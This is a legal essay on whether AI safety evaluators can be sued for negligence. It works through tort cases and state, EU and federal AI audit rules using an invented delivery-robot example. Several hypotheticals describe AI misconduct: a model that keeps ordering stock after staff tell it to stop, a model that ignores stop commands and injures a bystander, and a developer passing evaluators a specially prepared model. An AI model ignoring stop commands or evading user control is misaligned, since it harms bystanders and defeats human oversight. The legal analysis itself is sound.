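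The best guide to the legislature's purpose is its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

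This definition does not mention investors, and under section 25 a fall in the value of shares or other equity does not count as property damage or loss. The main effect is that a stock market crash cannot count toward the $1bn. The section does not stop an investor from suing under another law, but it could help an evaluator defend the claim. Touche Ross had to persuade the judges that Parliament had not been thinking of people who buy shares, whereas an evaluator could point to section 25 to show that Illinois legislators had considered share prices and excluded them.

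An investor would reply that the legislature could have sent the reports only to the Attorney General but chose to have them published. The law firm Cooley tells developers that outside verification increases confidence among "regulators, customers, investors and the public". But Lord Oliver rejected Bingham's similar argument about company audits, and a law firm's list of an audit's benefits is weak evidence of what legislators intended. According to the Daily Herald, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, gave a different reason for regulation, saying that governments build safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe".

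A claim can fail when the loss is not the kind the law was meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner still lost the case because the requirement was meant to stop disease spreading between animals. That claim was for breach of the statute itself, but an investor who used an Illinois audit to value shares would have much the same problem in negligence.

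Some deployers' losses fit the Act better than others'. The Act defines property to include intangible property, so if an unsupervised model emptied a business's accounts during a $1bn cyberattack, the business would have suffered the kind of loss the Act addresses. The delivery company in the invented example would find it harder to show such a loss. A model that keeps ordering stock after staff tell it to stop has arguably evaded its user's control, but £3m of unwanted stock falls far short of a catastrophe.

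The bystander with the broken leg is one person, and the definition requires more than 50. But the Act also uses the term "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. A developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to these incidents, and the evaluator checks whether the developer follows its framework. The bystander can therefore argue that the audit was partly about accidents like theirs. The evaluator would answer that the Act mostly treats such incidents as something to report afterwards.

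Even people whom the Act plainly protects may not be able to rely on its purpose alone. The clients in *Kwan* had put their money with one law firm, whereas a frontier model could hurt almost anyone. Someone trying to recover a purely financial loss would still have to explain why the evaluator owed a duty to them in particular, which is harder because the Act is meant to protect the whole public. Someone with a physical injury has other cases to rely on.

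Illinois is the reader most like the Law Society, because the Act names the officials who receive the report. Suppose an evaluator carelessly missed that a developer had abandoned its safety tests, and the state later spent $20m dealing with the resulting disaster. The state could argue that it would have acted sooner if it had known. But the Act does not empower Illinois officials to withdraw a model after a bad audit, whereas the Law Society could intervene in a dishonest firm and the Civil Aviation Authority could refuse a licence. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty for the developer's failure to follow its framework, but it is doubtful that a $1m penalty would have changed the behaviour of a company with revenues above $500m. The state might therefore struggle to prove that the careless audit caused its loss.

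### Enforcement by the Attorney General alone

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's penalties, and under Section 25 nothing in the Act creates a private right of action for violations. An evaluator would argue that legislators considered who should be able to sue and chose one public official. It would be odd if an evaluator could face thousands of private claims for missing a violation when the developer that committed it could face none under the Act.

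In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver who crashed at the crest of a hill argued that the council should have painted a warning on the road. The council had a statutory duty to promote road safety, but breaking it gave nobody a right to compensation. The House of Lords refused to use the same duty to create a claim in negligence, because that would have imposed a liability that Parliament had left out of the statute.

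But the evaluator's position differs from the council's. Mrs Gorringe complained that the council had done nothing, whereas an evaluator is paid to do a job, does it badly and signs the result. The House of Lords distinguished her case from those in which a public body had done something, or entered into a relationship, that would create a duty on ordinary principles. The duty in *Law Society v KPMG* also came from the common law, not from a statutory right to sue.

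Section 30 of the Illinois Act also supports the claimant. It provides that the Act's duties add to those under other laws, relieve nobody of existing obligations and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". An injured person can therefore still sue the developer in negligence, which answers the objection that the developer would escape too lightly. The ban on private claims under the Act thus seems to count neither for nor against a negligence claim, and the better reading is that the legislature did not change the law on evaluators' liability.

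Section 30 preserves existing claims but creates none, so an investor who has no claim against an evaluator under the ordinary law would still lose. An Illinois court would also begin with American law, which has its own rule on information supplied under a public duty, and with the state's statute on accountants' liability.

### California and Virginia

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to commission an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (enacted text on GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", evaluators that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must have procedures for suspending or removing an organization that misrepresents something in an audit report, has a conflict of interest or behaves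 in a way that casts doubt on its competence.

SB 813 does not require developers or deployers to hire one of these organisations. Its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, argued for more oversight by citing the risks AI could pose to humanity, according to CIO Dive. But the law defines a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier version also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. Evaluators could argue from this change that lawmakers decided against guaranteeing safety to the public, although bills lose provisions for many reasons, including cost and lobbying.

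If someone claims in court that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, the law also makes an audit's compliance with a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Legislators evidently expected private claims against developers and deployers to continue.

In the invented example, if the bystander sued the developer, the developer could show the court a clean audit. If the audit was careless, it might help defeat a good claim, and the bystander could argue that the evaluator should therefore be liable. The evaluator could reasonably reply that the audit isn't conclusive, so the bystander can challenge it in the case against the developer and doesn't need a separate claim.

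The second bill creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, avoid relationships that would impair their independence, and give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the Attorney General.

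Registration shows that an evaluator is allowed to do the work, but it does not prove that a particular model is safe. SB 813 requires the agency to state prominently that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Unlike Illinois, which requires publication, the digest describes a report that goes to the company under audit. These facts weaken any argument by an investor or deployer that registration is a promise of quality on which outsiders may rely.

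Virginia has not gone as far. Its HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California bills, compares the new auditors with the accounting firms whose signatures reassure financial markets. An investor might quote that comparison in court, but the evaluator would respond that Lord Oliver did not think reassuring financial markets was the purpose of company audits.

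If Virginia drafts a licensing law, it could include a paragraph stating who can sue a careless evaluator and for how much, questions that Illinois left open.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four parts. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor or evaluator.

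The accord is a commitment, not a statute. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and its text raises the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Desai objects that it doesn't define who may do the external assessment or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Her own firm sells such assessments, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined, which would make carelessness harder to prove. Under the Illinois Act, a court would at least know that the evaluator should have followed auditing standards.

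A court would have no statute to interpret, so it would look for the purpose of one of these assessments in the evaluator's contract and in what the evaluator knew. The accord itself helps outsiders only modestly. The White House meeting was meant to address the public's fears about AI, which suggests that the public should benefit. But the findings go to a committee of directors, which uses them to make sure the company fixes its problems. That is very close to Lord Oliver's description of a company audit, with directors in place of shareholders, so an investor who obtained the report would be in no better position than Caparo.

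If the company told the evaluator that it planned to show the report to particular customers, any duty the evaluator owed them would come from that knowledge, as in *Candler*, not from the accord.

Illinois lets developers comply with federal requirements instead of its own if the federal requirements include independent audits and the state decides that they are at least substantially equivalent. The accord would hardly qualify, since it requires nothing. A future federal law might qualify, and the purpose of the audit would then depend on that law's text.

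### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act follows the approach of product safety law. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Providers can do most of these assessments themselves, but some must involve an independent organisation called a notified body. These are mainly assessments of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and of AI in products like medical devices that already need outside approval. A frontier model does not need a notified body's approval just because it is powerful, so most work by METR and similar evaluators falls outside this system.

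Article 31 of the Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance for their assessments, unless their member state takes on the liability or is directly responsible for the assessment. It sets no minimum amount. The requirement suggests that EU legislators expected lawsuits against notified bodies, and it makes a successful claim more likely to be paid, but it doesn't show who they expected to sue. A provider whose product launch failed because of a careless assessment could sue the notified body under their contract, and the insurance would be just as useful for that claim.

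The Act's stated aims help outsiders more, because they include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A patient harmed by a medical device, or someone the police arrest because of a faulty face-recognition system, can plausibly argue that the assessment was for their benefit, but an investor in the company that made the system cannot. Even the patient may need more than the purpose of the law. The litigation over TÜV Rheinland's certification of a breast implant manufacturer showed that national law largely decides whether a notified body must compensate patients.

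These assessments have little track record. Under the original timetable, most of the rules for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under the proposed dates, the first Illinois audits would begin a month after the main EU rules.

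## When people are injured or property is damaged

In the invented example, the delivery robot broke the leg of a bystander who had never seen the evaluator's report. An investor or deployer who had never seen it would have no claim. But *Caparo* concerned financial loss, and courts have long treated people who certify aircraft, lifts and buildings differently when their mistakes injure someone.

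### The lift inspector and the food analyst

Denning's dissent in *Candler* was mainly about an investor, but it also dealt with injury. He imagined an analyst who carelessly tells a food manufacturer that a poisonous ingredient is harmless, and a lift inspector who carelessly reports that a dangerous lift is safe. He thought both would be liable to anyone hurt by the food or the lift, at least if nobody was likely to check the food or lift in the meantime. Lord Bridge quoted the dissent at length in *Caparo*, where the House of Lords approved its reasoning.

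A lift passenger who never read the inspector's report can be hurt because the building's owner relied on it and kept the lift running. Similarly, the delivery company relied on the evaluator's report when it let the model steer its robots, and the bystander was injured as a result. If Denning was right, an injured person can sue over a statement that only someone else relied on.

Other examples in the same dissent help evaluators. Denning said that a surveyor who inspects a yacht only to classify it for a register, and carelessly passes its mast as sound, isn't liable to the owner when the mast breaks. He also said that a scientist isn't liable to readers for careless statements in published work. When the bystander compares the evaluator to the lift inspector, the evaluator will respond that it is more like the scientist.

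### A home-built aircraft

Mr Collins built an aircraft from a kit. An inspector approved the construction and certified the aircraft as airworthy. The Popular Flying Association (PFA), a private company acting for the Civil Aviation Authority, then issued a certificate that the aircraft was fit to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox. The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger, Mr Perrett, who sued Mr Collins, the inspector and the PFA.

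In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), the Court of Appeal held, on a preliminary issue, that the inspector and the PFA both owed Mr Perrett a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse thought that a duty arises when a defendant's role gives it "a measure of control over and responsibility for" a situation that will injure people if it is dangerous. The inspector had that control because the aircraft could not lawfully take off without a certificate. *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, a commentary in a maritime law journal, concludes that the kind of harm was crucial, and that protecting health matters more than protecting wealth.

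The inspector and the PFA had tried to rely on the restrictive cases on economic loss. Hobhouse called this a fundamental attack on the principle that people must pay for foreseeable injuries they carelessly cause. He accepted that a claimant may have to show that it would be fair to recognise a new principle of liability, but he thought Mr Perrett was relying on an established one.

### The sinking of the Nicholas H

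Three years earlier, the Law Lords had reached the opposite result in a case about the Nicholas H, a ship that was carrying lead and zinc from South America when its hull cracked in February 1986. It anchored off Puerto Rico. At the US Coast Guard's urging, the owners called in Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), the ship's classification society, a private body that inspects ships against its own safety standards.

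NKK's surveyor, Mr Ducat, first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected because they would have had to unload the cargo at great expense. They made temporary repairs instead, and on 2 March Mr Ducat changed his mind and passed the ship as fit to continue. It sailed the same day. The new welding cracked on 3 March, and the ship sank on 9 March without loss of life.

The cargo was worth over $6m. Its owners settled with the shipowners for about $500,000, the legal limit on the shipowners' liability, which was based on the ship's tonnage. The cargo owners then sued NKK for the remaining $5.7m or so. They lost by four to one in the House of Lords in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), usually called *The Nicholas H*, even though the judges had to assume that Mr Ducat's carelessness sank the ship.

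Lord Steyn, for the majority, was willing to assume that the relationship between NKK and the cargo owners was close enough, but he thought a duty would be unfair. International rules divided the risks of a voyage between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. If cargo owners could recover the rest of their loss from NKK, it would probably pass the cost back to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of their limit on liability.

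Lord Steyn was also concerned about NKK itself, a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. He feared that the threat of lawsuits would make classification societies defensive and use up resources they needed for safety work. He thought they might even refuse to inspect the ships that most needed inspection.

He distinguished Mr Ducat's mistake from direct damage. If the surveyor had dropped a lighted cigarette into a hold full of combustible cargo, the claim might have been strong. An AI evaluator whose test damages a stranger's computer system is much closer to that example than an evaluator who writes a careless report.

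### Lord Lloyd's dissent

Lord Lloyd thought that Mr Ducat plainly owed a duty to the crew, whose lives were at risk, and that his relationship with the cargo was in some ways even closer. Mr Ducat had no legal right to stop the ship, but his "de facto control was absolute", because nobody would have sailed against his recommendation. An owner who ignored it risked losing the ship's classification. Without classification, insurance would have been too expensive and no sensible charterer would have hired the ship.

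Lord Lloyd asked what would happen if a surveyor carelessly told a fitter to secure a hatch with four bolts instead of the usual six. The fitter would be liable for cargo ruined by his own carelessness, so Lord Lloyd saw no reason to excuse the surveyor whose advice caused the same damage. He also pointed out that hospitals are often charities but are still liable for carelessness. No one had produced evidence of what the extra insurance would cost, and he was sceptical of an NKK executive's doubts about whether NKK could survive such claims.

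Lord Lloyd, dissenting, would have limited the duty to an emergency inspection of a loaded ship, excluding routine surveys. That seems a sensible answer to Lord Steyn's worry about 14,500 surveys, and Lord Lloyd's speech is the more convincing on Mr Ducat's control over the danger. But the majority's decision remains the law, and a non-profit AI evaluator could defend itself with much of what Lord Steyn said about NKK. METR, for example, might hesitate to examine the most dangerous models if each examination exposed it to claims from strangers.

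The evaluator would find it harder to use the argument about the shipping industry's bargain. The bystander had no contract with the developer or the delivery company, had not agreed to limit anyone's liability, and had not insured a cargo. Hobhouse thought *The Nicholas H* had no relevance to personal injury. Lord Reed's approach in *Robinson*, which was to follow settled principles without asking again whether the result is fair, supports the same conclusion.

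Damage to the delivery company's own property fits Lord Steyn's reasoning better. Suppose the runaway robots also wreck £400,000 of equipment in the company's warehouse, and its contract limits the developer's liability to £50,000. If the company could claim the other £350,000 from the evaluator, and the evaluator had an indemnity from the developer, the developer would pay the whole loss despite the limit. If a robot hits a neighbour's parked car, the neighbour has no such contract, so their claim is closer to the bystander's.

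### The wells in Bangladesh

Aid agencies installed more than four million shallow wells in rural Bangladesh so that people could stop drinking dirty pond water. Much of the well water contained arsenic, which put between 35 million and 77 million people at risk. According to the environmental law database InforMEA, the British Geological Survey reported on water samples from some of the wells in 1992 without testing for arsenic, and Binod Sutradhar, a villager who said the water had poisoned him, sued the Survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council. According to *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, 699 other villagers had suffered the same harm.

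Mr Sutradhar argued that the report had led the health authorities to believe the water was safe. A High Court judge let the claim go ahead, but the Court of Appeal rejected it by two to one. The House of Lords unanimously upheld that decision in 2006 and thought the claim hopeless. Nobody had asked the Survey to test whether the water was fit to drink, and the Survey had no connection with the project to supply drinking water. Its report listed the substances it had tested for, which did not include arsenic.

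In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, one judge said that the claim was "bound to fall at the proximity hurdle". The Survey would also have had a good defence on breach, because experts at the time generally saw no need to test such water for arsenic. According to Casemine's summary, *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council*, the Law Lords distinguished *Perrett* because the Survey had no control over the drinking water. The inspector in *Perrett* could keep the aircraft on the ground, while the Survey could at most influence what others did about the wells.

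*Sutradhar* also weakens an argument useful to injured claimants, that physical harm is naturally limited in how many people it affects. Tens of millions of people had drunk from those wells. A fault in one AI model could likewise reach every robot that uses it on the same day, so an evaluator might face thousands of injury claims over a single test.

### Power over the danger and the hazard examined

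In *Clay v Crump* (1964), an architect told a demolition contractor that it was safe to leave a wall standing, and the wall fell on a workman. The architect owed the workman a duty of care, even though the workman had not relied on anything the architect told him. In *The Nicholas H*, Lord Steyn distinguished the case because the architect had been primarily responsible for leaving the wall in a dangerous state. He thought NKK's role was secondary to the shipowners'.

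| Case | Harm | Could the defendant have stopped the danger? | Had it considered the hazard? | Duty of care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clay v Crump* | Injured workman | Yes, by having the wall taken down | Yes | Yes |
| *Perrett* | Injured passenger | Yes, by refusing a certificate | Yes | Yes |
| *The Nicholas H* | Lost cargo | In practice, yes | Yes | No |
| *Sutradhar* | Poisoned villager | No | No | No |

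Control and attention to the hazard explain every result except *The Nicholas H*, which depended on the special position of shipping and on the fact that only cargo was lost. The outcome might well have been different if a sailor had drowned. Even NKK's barrister was inclined to accept that Mr Ducat owed a duty to the crew.

The bystander's evaluator had tested for the hazard that caused the injury, which was the model failing to stop the robot when told. But the evaluator had no power over the developer or the delivery company, and it may not have known that anyone would use the model to steer robots on pavements. The case falls between *Clay* and *Sutradhar*. A court would probably let it go to trial, but the bystander's prospects would be uncertain.

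### An evaluator whose approval is needed

If the developer had promised its customers not to release any new version until the evaluator approved it, the evaluator would have had something close to the aircraft inspector's power. A careless approval would then have put the robots on the street, and the bystander's claim would be much stronger, particularly if the evaluator knew the model would control machinery.

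METR does not appear to have that kind of power. Its May 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 came when the public was already using the model, so even a damning opinion could not have prevented the release. Anthropic might have withdrawn the model in response, but the Bangladeshi authorities might also have responded to a warning about arsenic, and that possibility was not enough to give the Survey control.

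Commercial pressure can give an evaluator power that it doesn't have by law or contract. Shipowners obey classification societies because they need insurance. AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents, and if insurers began to refuse cover for uncertified agents, a certifier could keep an agent off the market as effectively as Mr Ducat could have kept the ship in port. A certifier that makes its certificate indispensable should therefore expect more claims from injured people.

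A body that sets safety rules can also be liable for leaving something out of them. In 1991 the boxer Michael Watson suffered a head injury in a title fight in London, and a delay in treating it left him with permanent brain damage. The British Boxing Board of Control had licensed him and controlled the sport, as the Law Gazette's *Negligence* notes. The board argued that it was only a regulator and that the organisers and promoters were responsible for medical help. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2000 and held the board liable. The operator of an AI safety standard might face a similar claim if it left out a test for a well-known danger, though it would usually have much less control over deployers than the board had over boxing.

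Insurance Times reported that Mr Watson was claiming about £1m. The board had no insurance for such a claim and went into administrative receivership after losing at trial.

An evaluator with the power to block a release might be tempted to refuse every doubtful model, since a model that stays off the market injures nobody, but this would cost the developer money. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive*, a bungee-jump operator complained that a government safety inspector had carelessly demanded too much of it. The Court of Appeal held in 1998 that the inspector owed the operator no duty of care because he was working under a statute that protected the public. A private evaluator wouldn't have the same protection against a developer that hired it, because the developer could sue for breach of contract.

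### A hazard tested badly and a hazard never tested

Now suppose the model did stop when told, but its vision system failed to detect the bystander in the dark. The evaluator had tested only the stop command and said so clearly in its report. The bystander's claim would be close to Mr Sutradhar's. The evaluator had no general duty to look for every danger, and nobody reading its report could have thought it had tested the robot's night vision.

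A longer report therefore carries more legal risk than a shorter one, since each extra test is another chance to make a careless mistake. This is awkward for safety, but it has some justification. A deployer that knows what the evaluator left out can have someone else test it, whereas a false result discourages retesting.

The report's wording also matters. "Safe for use on public pavements" would naturally cover night vision, even if the evaluator had never tested it. In *Sutradhar*, the Survey did not present its report as certifying that the water was fit to drink. If it had, it could hardly have relied on the list of tested substances later in the report.

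The contract also matters. If the delivery company had hired the evaluator to decide which dangers to examine before robots went onto the streets, choosing the tests would have been part of the job, and leaving out night vision would have been a careless way of doing it. No one gave the Survey a task like that in Bangladesh.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed PIP's quality system as its notified body. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the fraud. After French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, PIP became insolvent and women around the world sought compensation from TÜV.

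Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of notified bodies. In 2017 the EU court answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices themselves or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps. The court accepted that the law aimed to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a notified body must compensate them.

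The German court then rejected Ms Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no warning signs that TÜV should have acted on. In another case in 2020, the court held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients under German law if it failed in its duties.

A French court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. Two countries had applied the same EU rules to the same fraud, with very different results for patients.

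A developer could similarly deceive an AI evaluator, for example by supplying a specially prepared version of its model for testing. Under the EU court's approach, an evaluator doing a routine assessment would not have to assume that the developer was lying. But if the model it tested gave noticeably different answers from the one on sale, it would have to investigate.

### Product certifiers in America

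American courts often begin with section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It applies to someone who provides a service to another person, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties or their property. If the provider is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the provider may be liable in any of three situations:

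- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third party; or
- the harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the provider.

In *Hempstead v General Fire Extinguisher Corp* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man. He sued Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that had approved the design. A federal court in Delaware applied section 324A and let the claim go forward, even though Underwriters Laboratories had not made or sold the extinguisher. Someone who tests safety equipment can easily foresee who will get hurt if the test is careless.

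In *Hanberry v Hearst Corp* (1969), Zayda Hanberry slipped on her kitchen floor and blamed the soles of her shoes. She said she had bought them because they carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, whose publisher, Hearst, told readers it satisfied itself that products advertised in the magazine were good ones. A California appeal court allowed her to sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation. It refused to make Hearst liable without proof of carelessness, because Hearst would then have to pay even if the design was good and only a single pair was badly made.

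An AI deployer injured by a certified product could use *Hanberry*, but the bystander saw no seal and bought nothing, so section 324A is more useful. Read strictly, the section's third situation covers reliance only by the evaluator's client or the injured person. Here the client was the developer, but the delivery company relied on the report. The bystander could overcome this difficulty by showing that the developer had also relied on the evaluator, perhaps by cancelling its own stopping tests. That evidence would also support an argument that the evaluator had taken over the developer's duty to the public.

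The first situation is also difficult. The evaluator will argue that the model was just as dangerous before the report. The bystander's best reply is that the report led to the model being put in charge of robots, where a failure to stop could break someone's leg.

### The developer's own decision

An evaluator will usually argue that the real cause of the injury was the developer's decision to release the model, or the deployer's decision to use it. This defence is weak if the report led to that decision. Mr Collins chose to fly his aircraft, but the certificate was meant to prevent unsafe flights.

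The defence is much stronger if someone discovered the fault and carried on. If the developer's engineers had seen the model ignore stop commands a week after the report and released it anyway, a court might well decide that the evaluator's mistake no longer mattered. Denning's remark about the lift inspector is also relevant, because if the evaluator could reasonably expect the delivery company to test the stop command on its own robots before using them in public, it had less reason to think that strangers' safety depended on the report.

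More than one person can be liable for the same injury. In *Clay v Crump*, the workman succeeded against the architect, the demolition contractor and the building contractor. English law generally lets an injured person recover full damages from any one of the liable defendants, and the defendant who pays can then claim contributions from the others. If the developer and the delivery company were insolvent, the evaluator could end up paying all the bystander's damages even if a judge thought it only 10% to blame.

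The delivery company probably could not use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act to recover from the evaluator what it paid customers for their leaked addresses. But if it compensated the bystander for the broken leg, and the evaluator was also liable for that injury, it could claim a share from the evaluator.

### Deliberate misuse

Some evaluators test whether criminals could use a model to do harm. Suppose an evaluator carelessly reports that a model refuses to explain how to make explosives, and a man then uses that model to build a bomb.

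English courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime, but they sometimes do when guarding against the crime was part of the defendant's job. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked. He had to pay for the jewellery a thief stole while he was away. The evaluator in the bomb example was also working on the danger that materialised. But the decorator had promised one householder to look after the house, while the evaluator had no relationship with the victims and no control over the bomber.

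*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the same problem for American developers. A claim usually fails if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse, but developers would find that hard to argue because many experts, and the companies themselves, have publicly warned about misuse. The paper also notes that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, so states could differ in how they treat AI. An evaluator that had tested for the misuse in question would find it even harder than a developer to call it unforeseeable, but could say more convincingly that it never put the dangerous product into anyone's hands.

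### Proving that a careful test would have helped

The invented example assumes that the delivery company would not have used the model if the report had been accurate. In a real case, the bystander would have to prove this, and would first have to show that a careful test would have found the fault.

The bystander has to show that careful testing would probably have exposed the fault, which can be difficult if the fault is rare. Suppose the correct version of the model ignored one stop command in every 1,000, at random. An evaluator that gave it 500 commands would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), so the claim would fail. With 1,000 commands, the chance would be 63%. The chance passes 50% at about 690 commands, so the two sides' experts would argue about whether a competent evaluator would have run more than that, and no accepted standard would settle the question.

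English courts do not usually compensate people for losing a chance of avoiding an injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's carelessness delayed a patient's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The court awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. For the same reason, the bystander could not claim 39% of the damages.

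Even if a test had found the fault, the harm might still have happened. The developer might have blocked the report, or the delivery company might have read "stopped in 499 of 500 tests" and decided that was good enough. The best evidence would be how they responded to other bad results. It would help the bystander's case if the delivery company had turned down another model over a similar failure, and the evaluator's if the company had ignored its own staff's complaints.

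Finally, the bystander must show that the fault caused the accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that claimants may struggle to link a developer's conduct to a model's behaviour and then to a particular injury, especially when several companies contributed to the product. A robot can also fail to stop because of worn brakes or a lost phone signal. The bystander would need the robot's logs to establish which version of the model was running, whether the stop command reached it and what it did next.

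## Disclaimers, restricted-use reports and reliance letters

The evaluator in the invented example let the developer put its report on a website with no conditions attached. A few sentences setting conditions could have changed what the evaluator owed the delivery company, but would have had little effect on what it owed the bystander.

### What a notice can do

An evaluator might put any of these at the front of a report:

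- "We tested whether the model stops when told. We did not test its vision."
- "We wrote this report for the developer and accept no responsibility to anyone else."
- "If we have been negligent, we will pay no more than £300,000."

The statement about vision merely describes the work. The refusal of responsibility is meant to stop a duty of care from arising, as the bank's disclaimer did in *Hedley Byrne*. If a duty does arise, the £300,000 cap limits what the evaluator pays for breaking it.

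In *Hedley Byrne*, Lord Reid said that a person who knows someone is trusting his skill can stay silent, answer with a clear warning that he accepts no responsibility, or answer without one. If he answers without a warning, he has accepted some responsibility for taking care. For years after that decision, a clear warning usually protected the person who gave it.

Parliament changed this with the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*. Under section 2, a business cannot use a contract term or a notice to escape liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can do so for other kinds of loss only if the term or notice is reasonable. If the evaluator owed the bystander a duty, no disclaimer could defeat the claim for the broken leg. A disclaimer could defeat the delivery company's £3m claim only if it was reasonable.

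A warning to "test the stop command on your own robots before using them in public" could help the evaluator defend a claim by the bystander, even though it does not exclude liability, because it shows that the evaluator expected a further check.

The Act covers professions and public authorities as well as ordinary businesses, so it could apply to the UK's AI Security Institute. A non-profit that charges nothing might argue that it isn't running a business. But the Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, wanted it to cover disclaimers on advice that nobody had been obliged to give, so charging no fee shouldn't by itself exempt an evaluator.

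### The reasonableness test

Mrs Smith's valuation carried a disclaimer in red lettering, and the Harrises had signed a form saying that the council accepted no responsibility for the condition of the house. In *Harris*, the council argued that the form did not exclude liability for negligence, because it prevented any duty from arising, and without a duty there was no negligence for the Act to deal with. The Court of Appeal accepted this argument.

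The House of Lords rejected this argument. As Estates Gazette reports, Lord Templeman thought it would "emasculate" the Act, since anyone could avoid the Act by choosing the right words. Section 13 extends the Act's controls to notices that exclude the duty itself. Lord Griffiths concluded that courts should ask whether a duty would have existed without the notice. If so, the defendant must prove that relying on the notice is fair and reasonable.

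He listed four matters that a judge should always consider. The table applies them to the delivery company, assuming that the evaluator had disclaimed responsibility and would otherwise have owed the company a duty.

| Question | Mrs Smith and the surveyors | The delivery company and the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Did they have equal bargaining power? | No, she had no effective power to object | Probably not, if the company bought on standard terms |
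| Could the claimant practicably have got advice elsewhere? | Only by paying twice for the same service | In part, by trying the stop command itself |
| How difficult was the work? | Fairly elementary | Designing the tests may be hard, but checking the model's version is easy |
| Who could bear or insure the loss? | The surveyors, whereas she might have been ruined | Uncertain, since the loss is ten times the evaluator's fee |

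The question about difficulty matters most for AI evaluation. It seems reasonable for an evaluator to disclaim responsibility for a prediction about whether a model will deceive its users in two years, because nobody knows how to make such predictions reliably, but much less reasonable to disclaim responsibility for testing the wrong model. A notice that covers both equally may therefore be harder to defend than one limited to predictions.

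Evaluators will rely on another passage in Lord Griffiths's speech, where he said that "breathtaking sums of money" sometimes depend on professional advice, more than the adviser could insure against. He thought it might then be reasonable to exclude liability, or to limit it to the amount of the adviser's insurance. An evaluator whose certificate reaches 200 deployers could plausibly face losses of that size. A cap would be easier to justify than a complete exclusion, and under the Act a court assessing a cap must consider the defendant's resources and whether insurance was available.

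The buyer's experience also counts. In a 1984 case, isurv's *Stevenson v Nationwide Building Society* records, a valuer's disclaimer succeeded against an estate agent who had bought two shops, a maisonette and a flat. The buyer knew about such disclaimers and about the other surveys available. (Since 2015 a separate statute has governed notices aimed at consumers, so a modern Mrs Smith would use that one. The 1977 Act still governs notices aimed at businesses.)

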